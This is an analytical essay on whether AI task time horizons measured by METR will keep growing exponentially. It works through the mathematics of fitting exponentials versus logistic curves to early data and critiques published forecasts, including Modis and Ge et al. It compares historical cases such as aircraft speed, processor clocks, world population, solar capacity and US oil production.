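The day after METR's update, the technology writer Ramez Naam published the most quantitative objection so far. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts built on METR's chart with figures for AI agents at work inside OpenAI and Google, using horizons at 80% success. For the same models, the forecasts are 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as on Google's. Against the best model available on 1 September, the ratios are 133 and 177. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts imply.

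The larger ratios start from a forecast of 26.7 hours, so the real-work horizons behind them are about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. These are short, but at least the OpenAI figure fits other evidence. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 18 November 2026) reports that agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). If that figure and the 12-minute horizon describe the same kind of work, a logistic curve through them puts the 50% horizon at a little over two hours, about eleven times the 80% horizon. Results also varied widely by task, with agents passing 79% of the checks on training runs but failing about 75% of the complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models.

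Naam takes the Google figures from the company's model card for Gemini 4 Argon. Each company measured its own work, so the figures of 9 and 12 minutes are not a basis for ranking their models.

The 26.7-hour figure is less certain because it was converted from ECI scores into a METR horizon, not measured directly. The table above shows how much that conversion can shift at the top of the range. Naam lists the choice of ECI among the objections he has received.

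Another reply is that some of the tasks researchers give an agent are impossible, because the data are missing or the idea is wrong. Suppose an AI's 80% horizon on sound tasks is a fifth of its 50% horizon, and that 15% of real tasks are impossible. To succeed on 80% of all tasks, the AI must succeed on 94% of the sound ones (0.80 / 0.85). On METR's logistic curve, it reaches that rate only on tasks 25 times shorter than its 50% horizon on sound tasks. The impossible tasks cut the 80% horizon to a fifth of its length, but the 50% horizon only to about two thirds. If 20% of tasks were impossible, even a perfect agent could not exceed 80% at any task length.

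So a modest share of impossible tasks could explain much of Naam's gap, and would also fit the wide distance between OpenAI's 50% and 80% horizons. But a share just under 20% could explain a gap of almost any size, so this explanation is too flexible to settle the question by itself. Settling it would require counting how often skilled people fail at the same tasks.

Naam has little data from Anthropic, which some of his critics think is far ahead. The public cannot check whether it is, because Anthropic redacted METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removing most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative.

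Even if the 33-fold gap is real, we can't infer the growth rate from it. The gap amounts to five doublings, or a delay of about 18 months at METR's latest pace. In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, though both were growing at similar rates.

Of Naam's claims, only slower growth would undermine the forecasts, because delaying them by a fixed amount would not correct for it. That claim rests on four months of data, about one doubling on METR's trend, and on a mix of tasks that OpenAI does not hold constant. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) says the company's agents were handling increasingly complex tasks and succeeding more often. If researchers give better agents harder work, the measured horizon will lag behind the improvement.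 The same document describes an automated "research intern" that, under human direction, can carry out tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Those tasks are far longer than 12 minutes, but they are well defined, and the document gives no success rate.

### Questions to ask of a plotted quantity

- Does it have a maximum? The share of households with a telephone has to flatten, and the number of calls they make does not. Near a maximum, plot what remains: an error rate that falls from 2% to 1% has halved, though the score has moved by a single point.
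- What is one unit, and is it worth the same at both ends of the scale? Passengers, tonnes and dollars adjusted for inflation pass easily. Confirmed cases of a disease pass only while the amount of testing stays the same. An index usually fails, and percentage growth in it should be ignored.
- Who chose the quantity, and did they choose it before or after it rose? Any large field has dozens of measures, and the one that reaches the headlines is likely to be among the steepest. Ask for a second measure of the same thing in a different unit.
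- Can it still tell the best from the second best? Look at the margins of error on the latest points, which are usually the ones that carry a claim of takeoff. Then remove every point beyond the range in which the people who made the measure trust it, and see whether the claimed change is still there.

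## Fitting an exponential and an S-curve to the same early data

A logistic curve far below its ceiling is almost the same as an exponential. For most rising series, fitting both curves and keeping the better fit therefore does not reliably show whether growth will stay exponential or level off.

### When a ceiling becomes visible

In the logistic formula, A = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t0))), the exponential term is much larger than 1 long before the midpoint t0, so we can drop the 1. This leaves the exponential that the logistic follows at the start:

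E(t) = K · e^(r(t − t0))

Dividing the logistic by this matching exponential gives

A / E = 1 / (1 + e^(r(t − t0))) = 1 − A/K

The logistic is below its matching exponential by exactly a fraction A/K of the exponential's value, where A/K is the share of the ceiling the logistic has already reached. At 1% of the ceiling, the logistic is 1% lower than the exponential, and at the midpoint it is half as high.

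If each measurement can be off by 10%, a smaller shortfall can't be distinguished from noise, so the ceiling can't be detected until growth has reached about a tenth of it. Time horizons are much noisier. METR (2026) puts their historical error at about a factor of two in each direction. A single measurement with that much error cannot reveal a ceiling before the curve's midpoint, where growth is steepest. Several measurements together can reveal it earlier because their errors partly cancel.

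In practice the ceiling stays hard to detect for longer, because a fitted exponential can partly match the slowing data by growing slightly more slowly. Suppose we have eight exact readings from a logistic curve, one doubling time apart, with the last at 20% of the ceiling. The last reading is 20% below the exponential that the curve follows early on. But a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the readings, with a doubling time only 4% longer, is within 7% of every reading. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, found a similar result for cumulative US oil production. An exponential fitted the data from 1859 to 1951 about as well as a logistic did, although the logistic had reached about 20% of its ceiling by 1951.

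### Three ceilings and a four-month doubling time

Suppose a quantity doubles every four months while it is far below its ceiling. AI time horizons have grown at about this pace. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a METR estimate that they have doubled every 131 days since 2023. The table shows how much the quantity grows if the ceiling is 10, 100 or 1,000 times today's level.

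| Ceiling, as a multiple of today's level | Growth after 12 months | Growth after 24 months | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.7-fold | 8.8-fold | month 13 |
| 100 | 7.5-fold | 39-fold | month 27 |
| 1,000 | 7.9-fold | 60-fold | month 40 |
| None | 8-fold | 64-fold | never |

After a year, the curve with a ceiling of 100 is less than 7% below the exponential, and the curve with a ceiling of 1,000 is less than 1% below it. An exponential forecast for one year is therefore nearly right in both cases. After two years, the curve with a ceiling of 100 is 39% below the exponential, and a forecaster would have needed to know the ceiling in advance to predict this.

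In the last column, raising the ceiling tenfold delays the midpoint by only about 13 months, the time the quantity needs to grow tenfold. Someone who can guess the ceiling to within a factor of ten can therefore date the midpoint to within about a year, provided the growth rate is right and the curve is logistic.

### Three parameters and a little noise

A logistic curve has three unknowns: K, r and t0. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, points out in *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* that three perfect readings therefore determine it completely. For readings a, b and c at equal intervals, the ceiling is

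K = (b²(a + c) − 2abc) / (b² − ac)

If a, b and c are three evenly spaced readings, the formula for the ceiling of the logistic curve through them has the denominator b² − ac. On an exact exponential, b² equals ac, so the denominator is zero and there is no ceiling. Early on a logistic curve, b² and ac are nearly equal, so a small error in any reading can greatly change their difference and therefore the estimated ceiling.

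An S-curve with a ceiling of 100 has readings of a = 1, b = 2.78 and c = 7.48 at months 0, 6 and 12. The formula for the ceiling depends on the difference between b², which is 7.72, and ac, which is 7.48. With unrounded readings, it gives 100. If the last reading is 3.2% too high, the difference is zero and the fitted curve is an exponential with no ceiling. If the last reading is 10% too low, the formula gives a ceiling of 23.

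More readings would help with noise, but Armstrong's main objection is that nobody knows the real process is logistic. A logistic curve assumes that the growth rate falls in a straight line as the quantity rises. In an epidemic this would be true if everyone had the same number of friends, chosen at random, and met them equally often. When half the population had the disease, half of an infected person's friends would already have it, and the growth rate would be half what it was at the start. Real people have different numbers of friends, many of whom know each other, and they change their behavior when a disease spreads.

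*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) gives the extreme example of a curve whose growth rate stays at r until the quantity reaches half its ceiling, then falls steadily to zero. Below the halfway point the curve is exactly exponential, so even infinitely many perfect readings there contain no information about the ceiling. Sales of a new product could behave like this. The early buyers are enthusiasts, and if most customers decide differently, early sales figures do not show how many of them will buy.

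Sandberg and colleagues also simulated two epidemics, each in a population with a small and a large group. The groups' immunity and incubation periods differed between the two simulations. The case counts were the same for 18 days and then diverged sharply.

### Why fitted midpoints cluster around the present

In another simulated outbreak, Sandberg and colleagues refitted a logistic curve as new cases came in. Until the true midpoint at about day 20, the fitted midpoint stayed close to the day of the fit. They also found that early estimates of a ceiling tend toward twice the current level. For a logistic curve these are the same error, because the midpoint is at half the ceiling.

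Whatever the date, an exponential on a linear chart seems to have taken off recently, and an S-curve fitted to early data tends to show growth about to slow. Sandberg and colleagues therefore recommend treating an early estimate of the ceiling as a minimum. This advice assumes that the brake on growth tightens at least in proportion to the size reached. If growth slows sharply at low levels and more gently later, the estimate may be too high.

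A July 2020 study combined a logistic curve with machine learning and predicted 14.12 million coronavirus infections worldwide. By September 2021 the count was at least ten times as high. Later waves and government decisions were partly responsible, but such forecasts were usually too low.

Debecker and Modis tried to measure this uncertainty in 1994 by Monte Carlo simulation, adding random errors to data many times and refitting the curve each time. Modis applies their result to a logistic curve fitted to world population since the time of Christ, and gives the ceiling an uncertainty of up to 75% in either direction at 90% confidence. His chapter puts that ceiling at 1.75 trillion people and says the curve had reached 23% of it. These two figures are inconsistent, since the six billion people alive in 2000 were 0.3% of 1.75 trillion. If 23% is correct, the ceiling is about 26 billion, and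 an uncertainty of 75% gives a range of roughly 7 to 46 billion.

Even that wide a margin covers only errors in the data. It assumes that the logistic formula and the chosen period are right. In the same chapter, Modis fits an S-curve to population data from 1900 to 2009 alone, and the curve levels off below 10 billion. He calls its agreement with the data "astonishing".

### Modis's limit on growth after a knee

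Modis also uses the shortfall to argue that a knee limits future growth. His table shows that when the logistic reaches 13% of its ceiling, the matching exponential is 15% higher, a gap he thinks no one could overlook. So a curve that still looks exponential is below about 13% of its ceiling. He then argues that a process at less than 10% of its final size cannot have a serious impact on society, and compares it to a tree seedling that a rabbit can still eat. If a knee is the moment when the impact becomes serious, it must lie between 10% and 13% of the ceiling. *There Will Be No Singularity* concludes that this leaves room for growth by a factor of seven to ten. The longer chapter allows a factor of 14, because the knees he identifies in oil production and world population came at 7% and 8%.

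Only the first half of the argument follows from the mathematics, which shows that the ceiling is at least seven or eight times today's level. The maximum depends entirely on the comparison with a seedling. But a quantity's impact depends on its absolute size, so an epidemic can fill every hospital when 1% of the population is ill. His examples are also weak evidence, because he fitted the ceilings first and then picked dates that could serve as knees.

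AI time horizons quickly exceeded the limit. When GPT-4 came out in March 2023 with a horizon of 4 minutes, many people thought AI had just begun to have a serious impact. Fourteen times that horizon is 56 minutes, and two years later OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 92 minutes.

Modis deserves credit for publishing forecasts that others could check, and one was very good. When alarming predictions about AIDS were common, he fitted an S-curve to the disease's share of US deaths up to 1988. The curve leveled off at 2.3% in the 1990s. The data followed it until 1995, then deaths fell as treatment improved.

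His forecasts of 2012 did worse:

- He expected internet use outside the United States and the European Union to rise from 18% of people to a ceiling of 33% in ten years, followed by a lull. The number of users worldwide more than doubled between 2010 and 2020, and more than two thirds of all people are now online.
- He expected US economic growth to slow steadily from 2013. Growth in the following decade averaged more than 2% a year, faster than in the decade before. The logistic had fitted the past about three times better than the exponential by his chosen measure.
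- He expected transistor counts on microprocessors to rise less than eightfold before leveling off. Intel's Poulson chip of 2012 had 3.1 billion transistors, and Apple's M1 Max, a laptop chip of 2021, had 57 billion.
- He dated 28 "milestones" in the history of the universe and fitted both curves to the amount of change each one brought. The exponential implied infinite change by about 2023, which was plainly wrong. The logistic put the next milestone in 2033, which is still open, though people disagree about what counts as a milestone.

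### An S-curve for AI time horizons

The best-known recent attempt to fit an S-curve to early data is a paper that Ge and two colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania released in February 2026. They fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons, in minutes, of the 15 models that METR counted as the state of the art, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve that minimized the mean squared error had its inflection point at 6 June 2025. Its error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, so the logistic typically missed by about 5 minutes and the exponential by about 18.

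METR had fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the time horizons, so missing by a factor of two counted the same for an early model as for a recent one. When error is measured in raw minutes, the newest models determine almost all of the result, because only four of the 15 had horizons above an hour. The comparison therefore judged METR's curve by a different measure of error from the one METR had used to fit it.

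The horizons were 92 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 137 minutes for GPT-5 in August, so the fitted curve must have been at about 105 minutes at its inflection point on 6 June. A logistic is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, so we estimate a ceiling of about 210 minutes.

Such a curve fits the early models very badly. If it also passes through o1's 40 minutes in December 2024, it puts GPT-4 at about 20 seconds instead of 4 minutes. When errors are measured in squared minutes, this twelvefold miss adds less to the total error than a four-minute miss on GPT-5.

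Ge and colleagues also proposed a forecast in which an AI model's horizon is its base ability multiplied by a boost from reasoning, with each following its own S-curve. In their fit, base ability reached its inflection point on 21 November 2024, and reasoning would reach its own on 6 June 2026. The forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then leveled off.

The idea is reasonable, since a new technique often produces rapid gains that later run out. But the reported errors show that the comparison means little. The two-component model has an error of 204, more than seven times that of the single S-curve. Yet the single S-curve is just the two-component model with no contribution from reasoning, so the two-component model could not have fitted worse if both were fitted by the same measure. A version with two exponentials has an error of 2,875, although it also contains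 METR's plain exponential as a special case.

The paper also has a proof that several S-curves multiplied together first grow exponentially and then level off. This is correct, but a product of quantities that each have a ceiling must have a ceiling too. Nor can such a product ever speed up. Its growth rate is the sum of the growth rates of its parts, which all fall over time, so its doubling time can only get longer. METR's doubling time got shorter, from 196 days averaged over 2019 to 2025 to 131 days since 2023. (The model that Ge and colleagues fitted can speed up, because the boost from reasoning switches on partway through, but the proof does not cover that version.)

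### How the S-curve fared on later data

A model had probably exceeded the ceiling of three and a half hours before the paper appeared. On 19 December 2025 METR added Claude Opus 4.5 to its chart with a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes. The 95% interval extended down to 1 hour 49 minutes, so this result alone did not prove that the ceiling had been exceeded. The paper's 15 models do not include Claude Opus 4.5.

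On 20 February 2026, eleven days after the date on the paper, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, with an estimated time horizon of about 14.5 hours and an interval from 6 to 98 hours, according to Aigazine's *Claude Opus 4.6 Sets New AI Task Time Horizon Record*. Two weeks later METR corrected a penalty term in its fitting procedure that had made the curves of success against task length too shallow, which lengthened the 50% horizons of the strongest models. The correction cut recent horizons by up to 20% and reduced the estimate for Opus 4.6 to 11 hours 59 minutes.

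METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tests how much the figure depends on other choices. With only the private tasks, which AI developers cannot have seen, the horizon of Opus 4.6 falls to 7 hours 11 minutes. Five public tasks in machine-learning research caused almost all of the difference. Several of METR's alternative fits also adjust for errors in the human times, and the lowest estimate among these is 5 hours 9 minutes. Even that is well above the S-curve's ceiling, although METR measured Opus 4.6 on a larger set of tasks than Ge and colleagues used.

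The exponential also did poorly, which critics of the paper seldom mention. Starting from GPT-5's horizon, METR's original seven-month doubling time predicts about 4 hours six months later, a 131-day doubling time predicts about 6, and the S-curve predicts just over 3. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours. Only the 6-hour forecast falls within METR's interval, which starts at 5.3 hours. A single noisy result is weak evidence for any curve, but METR's later measurements, of Claude Mythos Preview in May and with the longer suite in November, also suggested faster growth than the S-curve predicted. The leveling off that the two-component model projected for the second half of 2026 has not happened.

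The Astral Codex Ten blog post *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* ranks the paper first in its "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame", ahead of repeated UN projections that falling birth rates were about to level out. The post suggests judging a poorly understood trend by how long it has already lasted.

Ge and colleagues had disclaimed any rigorous forecast of their own and called further exponential improvement "a plausible viewpoint". The version for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, *Position*, keeps the disclaimer but has a bolder title, in which AI capabilities "are not increasing exponentially". They also said that they fitted the curve to find the inflection point, not to predict the future. But dating the inflection point of a logistic is a prediction, because it fixes the ceiling at twice the level on that date and implies that yearly gains will shrink from then on. The disclaimer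 covers their projections for 2029, but not their incorrect claim that the inflection point had already passed.

Their broader point has held up better. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reanalyzes METR's results up to GPT-5.2. Four kinds of trend in the models' ability fit the data about equally well: a straight line (which means exponential growth in horizons), two curves that bend upward, and one that levels off. The straight line reaches a one-month horizon in September 2028 and the upward curves reach it in November 2027 and January 2028, but the curve that levels off almost never reaches it. The reanalysis also tried a hyperbola, but the estimated date when it reaches infinity barely moved from the initial assumption, so the data held no information about that date.

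### METR's reason for not fitting a logistic

METR says it doesn't use a logistic curve because it has seen no sign that growth is slowing. It also notes that the left side of a logistic looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

The example of the three readings shows that the second reason is right. The absence of a slowdown is weaker evidence, because it only rules out ceilings that are close. With 10% noise, a series that still looks exponential could have a ceiling ten times its current level, in which case it would grow 4.7-fold over the next three doubling times instead of eightfold. With errors of a factor of two, the ceiling could be much closer. METR's exponential is therefore a good summary of the past and a reasonable forecast for a year or so, but it is not evidence that there is no ceiling.

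METR's data may also show a false slowdown. Once models pass the easy range of 2 to 30 minutes that Nguyen and Fithian identified, their time horizons will rise more slowly even if the models keep improving steadily. On a logarithmic chart, this slower rise looks like the start of a plateau.

### A procedure for fitting early data

The first step is to fit both curves to the logarithms of the data, using the same measure of error. Errors in sales, case counts and time horizons tend to be proportional to the values themselves, so this gives old and new points similar weight. If the preferred curve changes when the fit uses raw values, the result depends on a few recent points.

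The next step is to report every ceiling that the data allow. To find them, an analyst can try a series of values for K, find the best r and t0 for each, and keep every K that fits about as well as the best one. Early data usually give a minimum for K but no maximum. The minimum is roughly the current level divided by the relative error, so it is about ten times the current level if measurements are accurate to 10%. Modis suggests fitting several times with different weights on the points and keeping the highest ceiling. This guards against ceilings that are too low, but it would not have helped someone who only tried fits like the one by Ge and colleagues, which gave most weight to recent points and produced a ceiling far too low.

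To narrow the range, look for a ceiling outside the data. A disease cannot infect more people than there are. If each case infects R0 others at the start and people mix at random, infections stop growing once a share of 1 − 1/R0 has been infected, which is half the population for an R0 of 2 and two thirds for an R0 of 3. Once K is known, the logistic formula becomes a straight line:

ln(A / (K − A)) = r(t − t0)

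This leaves only two unknowns, and the midpoint is where the line crosses zero. If the points bend away from a straight line, either the assumed ceiling or the logistic formula is wrong. Time horizons have no natural ceiling, so any limit would have to come from the money, chips, electricity and data that go into AI models.

Knowing the growth rate from other sources also helps, though how much is uncertain. Sandberg and colleagues estimated the ceiling of a logistic curve from five noisy readings taken before the midpoint, and repeated this 500 times. The true ceiling was 1, and the average estimate was 0.88 when they did not know the growth rate and 1.04 when they did. Both results look better than they are, because the method assumed that the ceiling lay between 0 and 2, a range centered on the right answer.

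A final test is to fit both curves to all but the most recent data, then compare their errors on the held-out data in logarithms. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) ranks its candidate curves by how well they predict data left out of the fit. The held-out period has to be long enough for the curves to differ by more than the noise. If the doubling time is four months and the ceiling is 100 times the level at the start of that period, the curves differ by less than 7% after one year and by 39% after two, so a one-year test on data with 10% errors probably wouldn't tell them apart.

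## Comparing with technologies that levelled off and those that did not

Because early data rarely show a ceiling, people arguing about a rising curve often cite precedents. Sceptics mention aircraft, which stopped getting faster fifty years ago, and enthusiasts mention solar power, which outgrew official projections year after year. Whether a precedent applies depends mostly on why its growth stopped or continued.

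### Aircraft speed

The Wright brothers flew at 61 km/h in 1905, and in April 1939 a specially built Messerschmitt reached 755 km/h. The record had doubled about every nine years. But propeller tips move faster than the aircraft and lose thrust as they near the speed of sound, which limited further gains. The 1939 record for piston-engined aircraft stood for thirty years, until Darryl Greenamyer beat it by 3%.

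After jets took over, the speed record rose from 976 km/h, set by a British Gloster Meteor in November 1945, to 3,331 km/h, set by an American YF-12A in May 1965. That was a doubling every eleven years. In July 1976 a close relative of the YF-12A, the SR-71 Blackbird, reached 3,530 km/h, only 6% more. No crewed air-breathing aircraft had matched it as of 2026, according to the defense site 19FortyFive. If the record had kept doubling every eleven years after 1965, it would now be about 150,000 km/h, almost four times the speed needed to leave the Earth.

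Astral Codex Ten attributes the plateau in aircraft speed to ramjets reaching their limit and to a lack of will to build anything better. The lack of will matters more. Friction at such speeds heats an aircraft's skin to hundreds of degrees, which makes the aircraft expensive to build and run, but the rocket-powered X-15 carried a pilot at 7,274 km/h in 1967. By then satellites could photograph the Soviet Union and missiles could reach it, so few customers needed a faster aircraft.

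Forecasters did not foresee that airliner speeds would level off. In the 1960s the US aviation authority expected airlines to be flying about 500 supersonic airliners by 1990. Congress stopped funding the American model in 1971, and airlines put only 14 Concordes into service.

### Processor clock speed

A processor's clock speed is the number of steps it takes per second. Intel's first microprocessor ran at 0.74 megahertz in 1971, and its Pentium 4 reached 3,800 megahertz (3.8 gigahertz) in November 2004. Clock speed doubled every 2.7 years on average over that period, and every 21 months in its last decade. In June 2001 Intel said it would be able to build processors running at nearly 20 gigahertz by about 2007. In 2024 its fastest desktop chip ran at 6.2 gigahertz in short bursts. At the average growth rate since 2004, clock speed would double every 27 years.

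The cause was heat. The power a transistor uses is proportional to its capacitance (how much charge it holds per volt), the square of the voltage, and the clock speed. When engineers shrank a transistor to 0.7 times its former length and width, capacitance and voltage also fell to about 0.7 times their old values, and the clock could run 1.4 times as fast. Power per transistor therefore halved, and twice as many transistors fitted on the same area, so the chip ran no hotter.

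This stopped working when the voltage reached about one volt, because transistors at lower voltages leak current even when switched off. With the voltage fixed, each shrink doubled the heat per square millimeter unless the clock speed stayed the same. Manufacturers kept the clock speed nearly constant and used the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip.

### The growth of science

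The historian of science Derek de Solla Price gave the classic argument that a long exponential must be about to bend. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) he estimated that the number of scientists and journals had doubled roughly every 15 years for three centuries. He pointed out that at this rate there would be two scientists for every man, woman, child and dog within a century. He concluded that growth had to turn logistic, and suspected that science had already passed its midpoint in the 1940s or 1950s.

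Price also explained the statistic that 80 to 90% of all the scientists who ever lived are alive now, which people still quote as a sign of special times. If the number of scientists doubles every 15 years and a scientist lives for 45 years after entering the field, that period covers three doublings. The share alive is then 1 − 1/8, or 87.5%, and it would have been the same in 1700.

A logistic curve that has passed its midpoint can at most double. Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2021), in *Growth rates of modern science*, found that publications had grown by 4.1% a year over the long run, doubling every 17 years, without levelling off. Hanson and colleagues (2024), in *The strain on scientific publishing*, counted 1.9 million articles in the two main databases in 2016 and 2.8 million in 2022, a growth rate of 6.6% a year.

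Price was partly right that science would hit a ceiling. His argument was strongest for people and money, and US research spending has risen only from about 2.8% of GDP in 1964 to about 3.5% now. The number of papers was a poor measure of that ceiling because it kept growing as other countries, above all China, built up their own research and as each scientist published more. Hanson and colleagues say that the number of articles has grown faster than the number of working scientists.

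### World population and the doomsday formula

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, made the opposite error. The three worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois. Most population models assumed that crowding slows growth, which leads to a logistic curve. They argued that people are different because they communicate and form coalitions, and can therefore act almost as a single player in a game against nature. A larger population would then be better at surviving, so the growth rate would rise with N, the number of people:

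dN/dt = a0 · N^(1 + 1/k)

The solution is a hyperbola with three unknowns: the constant K, the exponent k and the date t0 on which N becomes infinite.

N = K / (t0 − t)^k

They collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958 and fitted the curve by least squares:

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The estimates typically differed from the curve by 7%. Under this formula, each doubling takes about half the time left until t0. The authors added that Charlemagne could have used it to date doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They rejected the common fear of famine because technology had always kept up with population growth. They wrote that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would "be squeezed to death."

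The decimal .87 in the fitted date falls in mid-November, but the date had an error of 5.5 years either way. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. Rocha (2026), who had discussed the paper with von Foerster, says in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* that the forecast was also tongue-in-cheek. It was meant to show that past data cannot predict a system that regulates itself, and to urge people to act. The paper did propose a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold families to a little over two children.

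The formula can be compared with the UN's estimates:

| Year | Formula | UN estimate | Growth rate in the formula | Actual growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 3.59 billion | 4.07 billion | 1.9% | about 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.88 billion | 6.17 billion | 3.7% | about 1.4% |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.89 billion | 14.4% | about 1.0% |

In 1975 the formula's estimate was 12% too low, so the population was ahead of a curve that goes to infinity. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that the population was still slightly ahead in 1994, halfway to the predicted doomsday. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula only began to lose accuracy around 1993.

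The growth rate had turned much earlier. It peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s, within a few years of the paper, and has fallen ever since. In 1994 the formula's total was within 1% of the true one, but its growth rate was 3.0% and the real rate was about 1.5%. The totals matched because the two curves happened to be crossing, so a comparison of totals alone would have shown the forecast at its most accurate just as it was about to fail. Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025), in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, also looked at growth rates and found that the hyperbola describes about 290 years very well, but that a different pattern has held for the last six decades.

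Population growth slowed without anything running out. Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* describes a model by the economist Michael Kremer that produces the same hyperbola. In it, more people have more ideas, and better technology feeds more people. The model holds income per person at subsistence, so all extra output goes to supporting more people. That link broke in the twentieth century, when extra output increasingly made people richer and richer people had fewer children. Women had five children on average in 1950 and have 2.24 now, according to F&D (2025), the magazine of the International Monetary Fund. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing smaller families.

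### Plateaus that forecasters expected too early

In 2009 the world had 23 gigawatts of solar power, and the International Energy Agency's (IEA) *World Energy Outlook* projected 244 gigawatts by 2030. The world passed that level in 2016. The agency's main scenario repeatedly showed annual installations staying roughly flat, but they rose each year. The IEA replies that its scenarios show what would follow from existing policies and are not forecasts. That describes the method fairly, but governments and companies used the numbers as forecasts, and nearly all the errors were underestimates.

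Solar capacity grew by about 44% a year from 2009 to 2016 and by about 28% a year from then until 2024, when it passed 2,200 gigawatts. Astral Codex Ten therefore overstates the case in saying that solar deployment has grown at the same rate every year. The IEA was right that growth would slow but wrong about when and by how much.

UN demographers made a similar mistake about falling birth rates. Do the Math's *whiff after whiff* (2024) compares their projections since 2010 with what happened. South Korea's fertility fell from 1.22 children per woman in 2010 to 0.91 in 2019, while successive projections showed a recovery beginning almost at once. In Finland, which has excellent records, fertility fell from 1.86 to 1.36 while projections showed a similar recovery. Bhutan's fertility was already below the level projected for 2040.

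This sample favors the blog's conclusion, because it starts from the countries where fertility fell most. A commenter on the blog who has published on the subject objects that fertility fell less than the UN expected in most of the countries where most future births will occur. The Economist's *The UN revises down its population forecasts* reports that the UN has a good record on the global total despite mistakes on individual countries. Errors in opposite directions would explain this. Even so, the data show little sign of a minimum at which fertility stops falling. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, fitted trends for 236 countries and territories since 1950. They found 219 downward trends, none of them levelling off, and think that humanity is probably now below replacement fertility.

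The US oil peak is the most instructive of these cases because the forecast looked right for so long. In 1956 M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, reasoned that the area under the curve of yearly production must equal the total recoverable oil. He calculated that production would peak around 1965 if that total was 150 billion barrels, and around 1970 if it was 200 billion. Production peaked in 1970 at 9.6 million barrels a day and had fallen to 5 million by 2008.

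Then companies combined horizontal drilling with hydraulic fracturing, which cracks rock with high-pressure water, to get oil out of shale. Production passed the old record in 2018 and reached about 13 million barrels a day in 2023. The United States has now pumped roughly 250 billion barrels, more than Hubbert's higher estimate of all the oil it would ever produce. His mathematics was sound, but the recoverable total depended on price and technology. Modis was still presenting US oil as a model S-curve in 2012, four years after production had turned upward. The rise barely showed because he plotted the running total since 1859, which was already some 200 billion barrels.

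| Quantity | Growth | What happened next | What forecasters had expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft speed record | Doubled every 9 to 11 years until 1965 | Rose 6% by 1976, not at all since | 500 supersonic airliners by 1990 |
| Processor clock speed | Doubled every 2.7 years until 2004 | 2.6% a year | Nearly 20 gigahertz by about 2007 |
| World population | Growth rate rose to over 2% in the 1960s | Growth rate fell below 1% | Infinity in 2026, give or take 5.5 years |
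| Scientific papers | Doubled about every 15 years | Still growing 4 to 7% a year | Midpoint already passed by the 1950s |
| Solar capacity | 44% a year, 2009 to 2016 | 28% a year, 2016 to 2024 | 244 gigawatts by 2030, reached in 2016 |
| South Korean fertility | Fell from 1.22 to 0.91, 2010 to 2019 | Fell to 0.72 in 2023 | An early recovery |
| US oil production | Peaked in 1970 | Halved by 2008, then set new records from 2018 | A peak by 1970, then lasting decline |

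### One S-curve after another

Jets replaced propellers, and chipmakers turned from faster clocks to more processors. Kurzweil bases his argument on successions like these. He says that each technology follows an S-curve, but that a new one takes over as the old one nears its limit, which keeps the overall trend exponential. His main example is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys. By his account, it kept rising as computers moved from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits.

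If each technology has a ceiling m times as high as the last and arrives d years later, the envelope, the curve drawn over all of them together, grows at a continuous rate of ln m / d. With ceilings that rise tenfold every ten years, that rate is 0.23, or 26% a year, even though each technology levels off. If the successors arrive 15 and then 20 years apart, growth of the envelope slows to 17% and then 12%. For growth to stay exponential, successors must keep arriving as quickly or bring gains large enough to make up for the delay.

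Modis agrees that S-curves follow one another, but he says that their envelope is an S-curve too. His examples are the discovery of the stable chemical elements, in four phases over three centuries, and the building of Italy's railways, in three waves. Both had to end because the number of stable elements and the size of Italy are limited. These examples show that an envelope can saturate when the total is fixed, but they are little evidence about quantities such as computing power, whose limits nobody knows.

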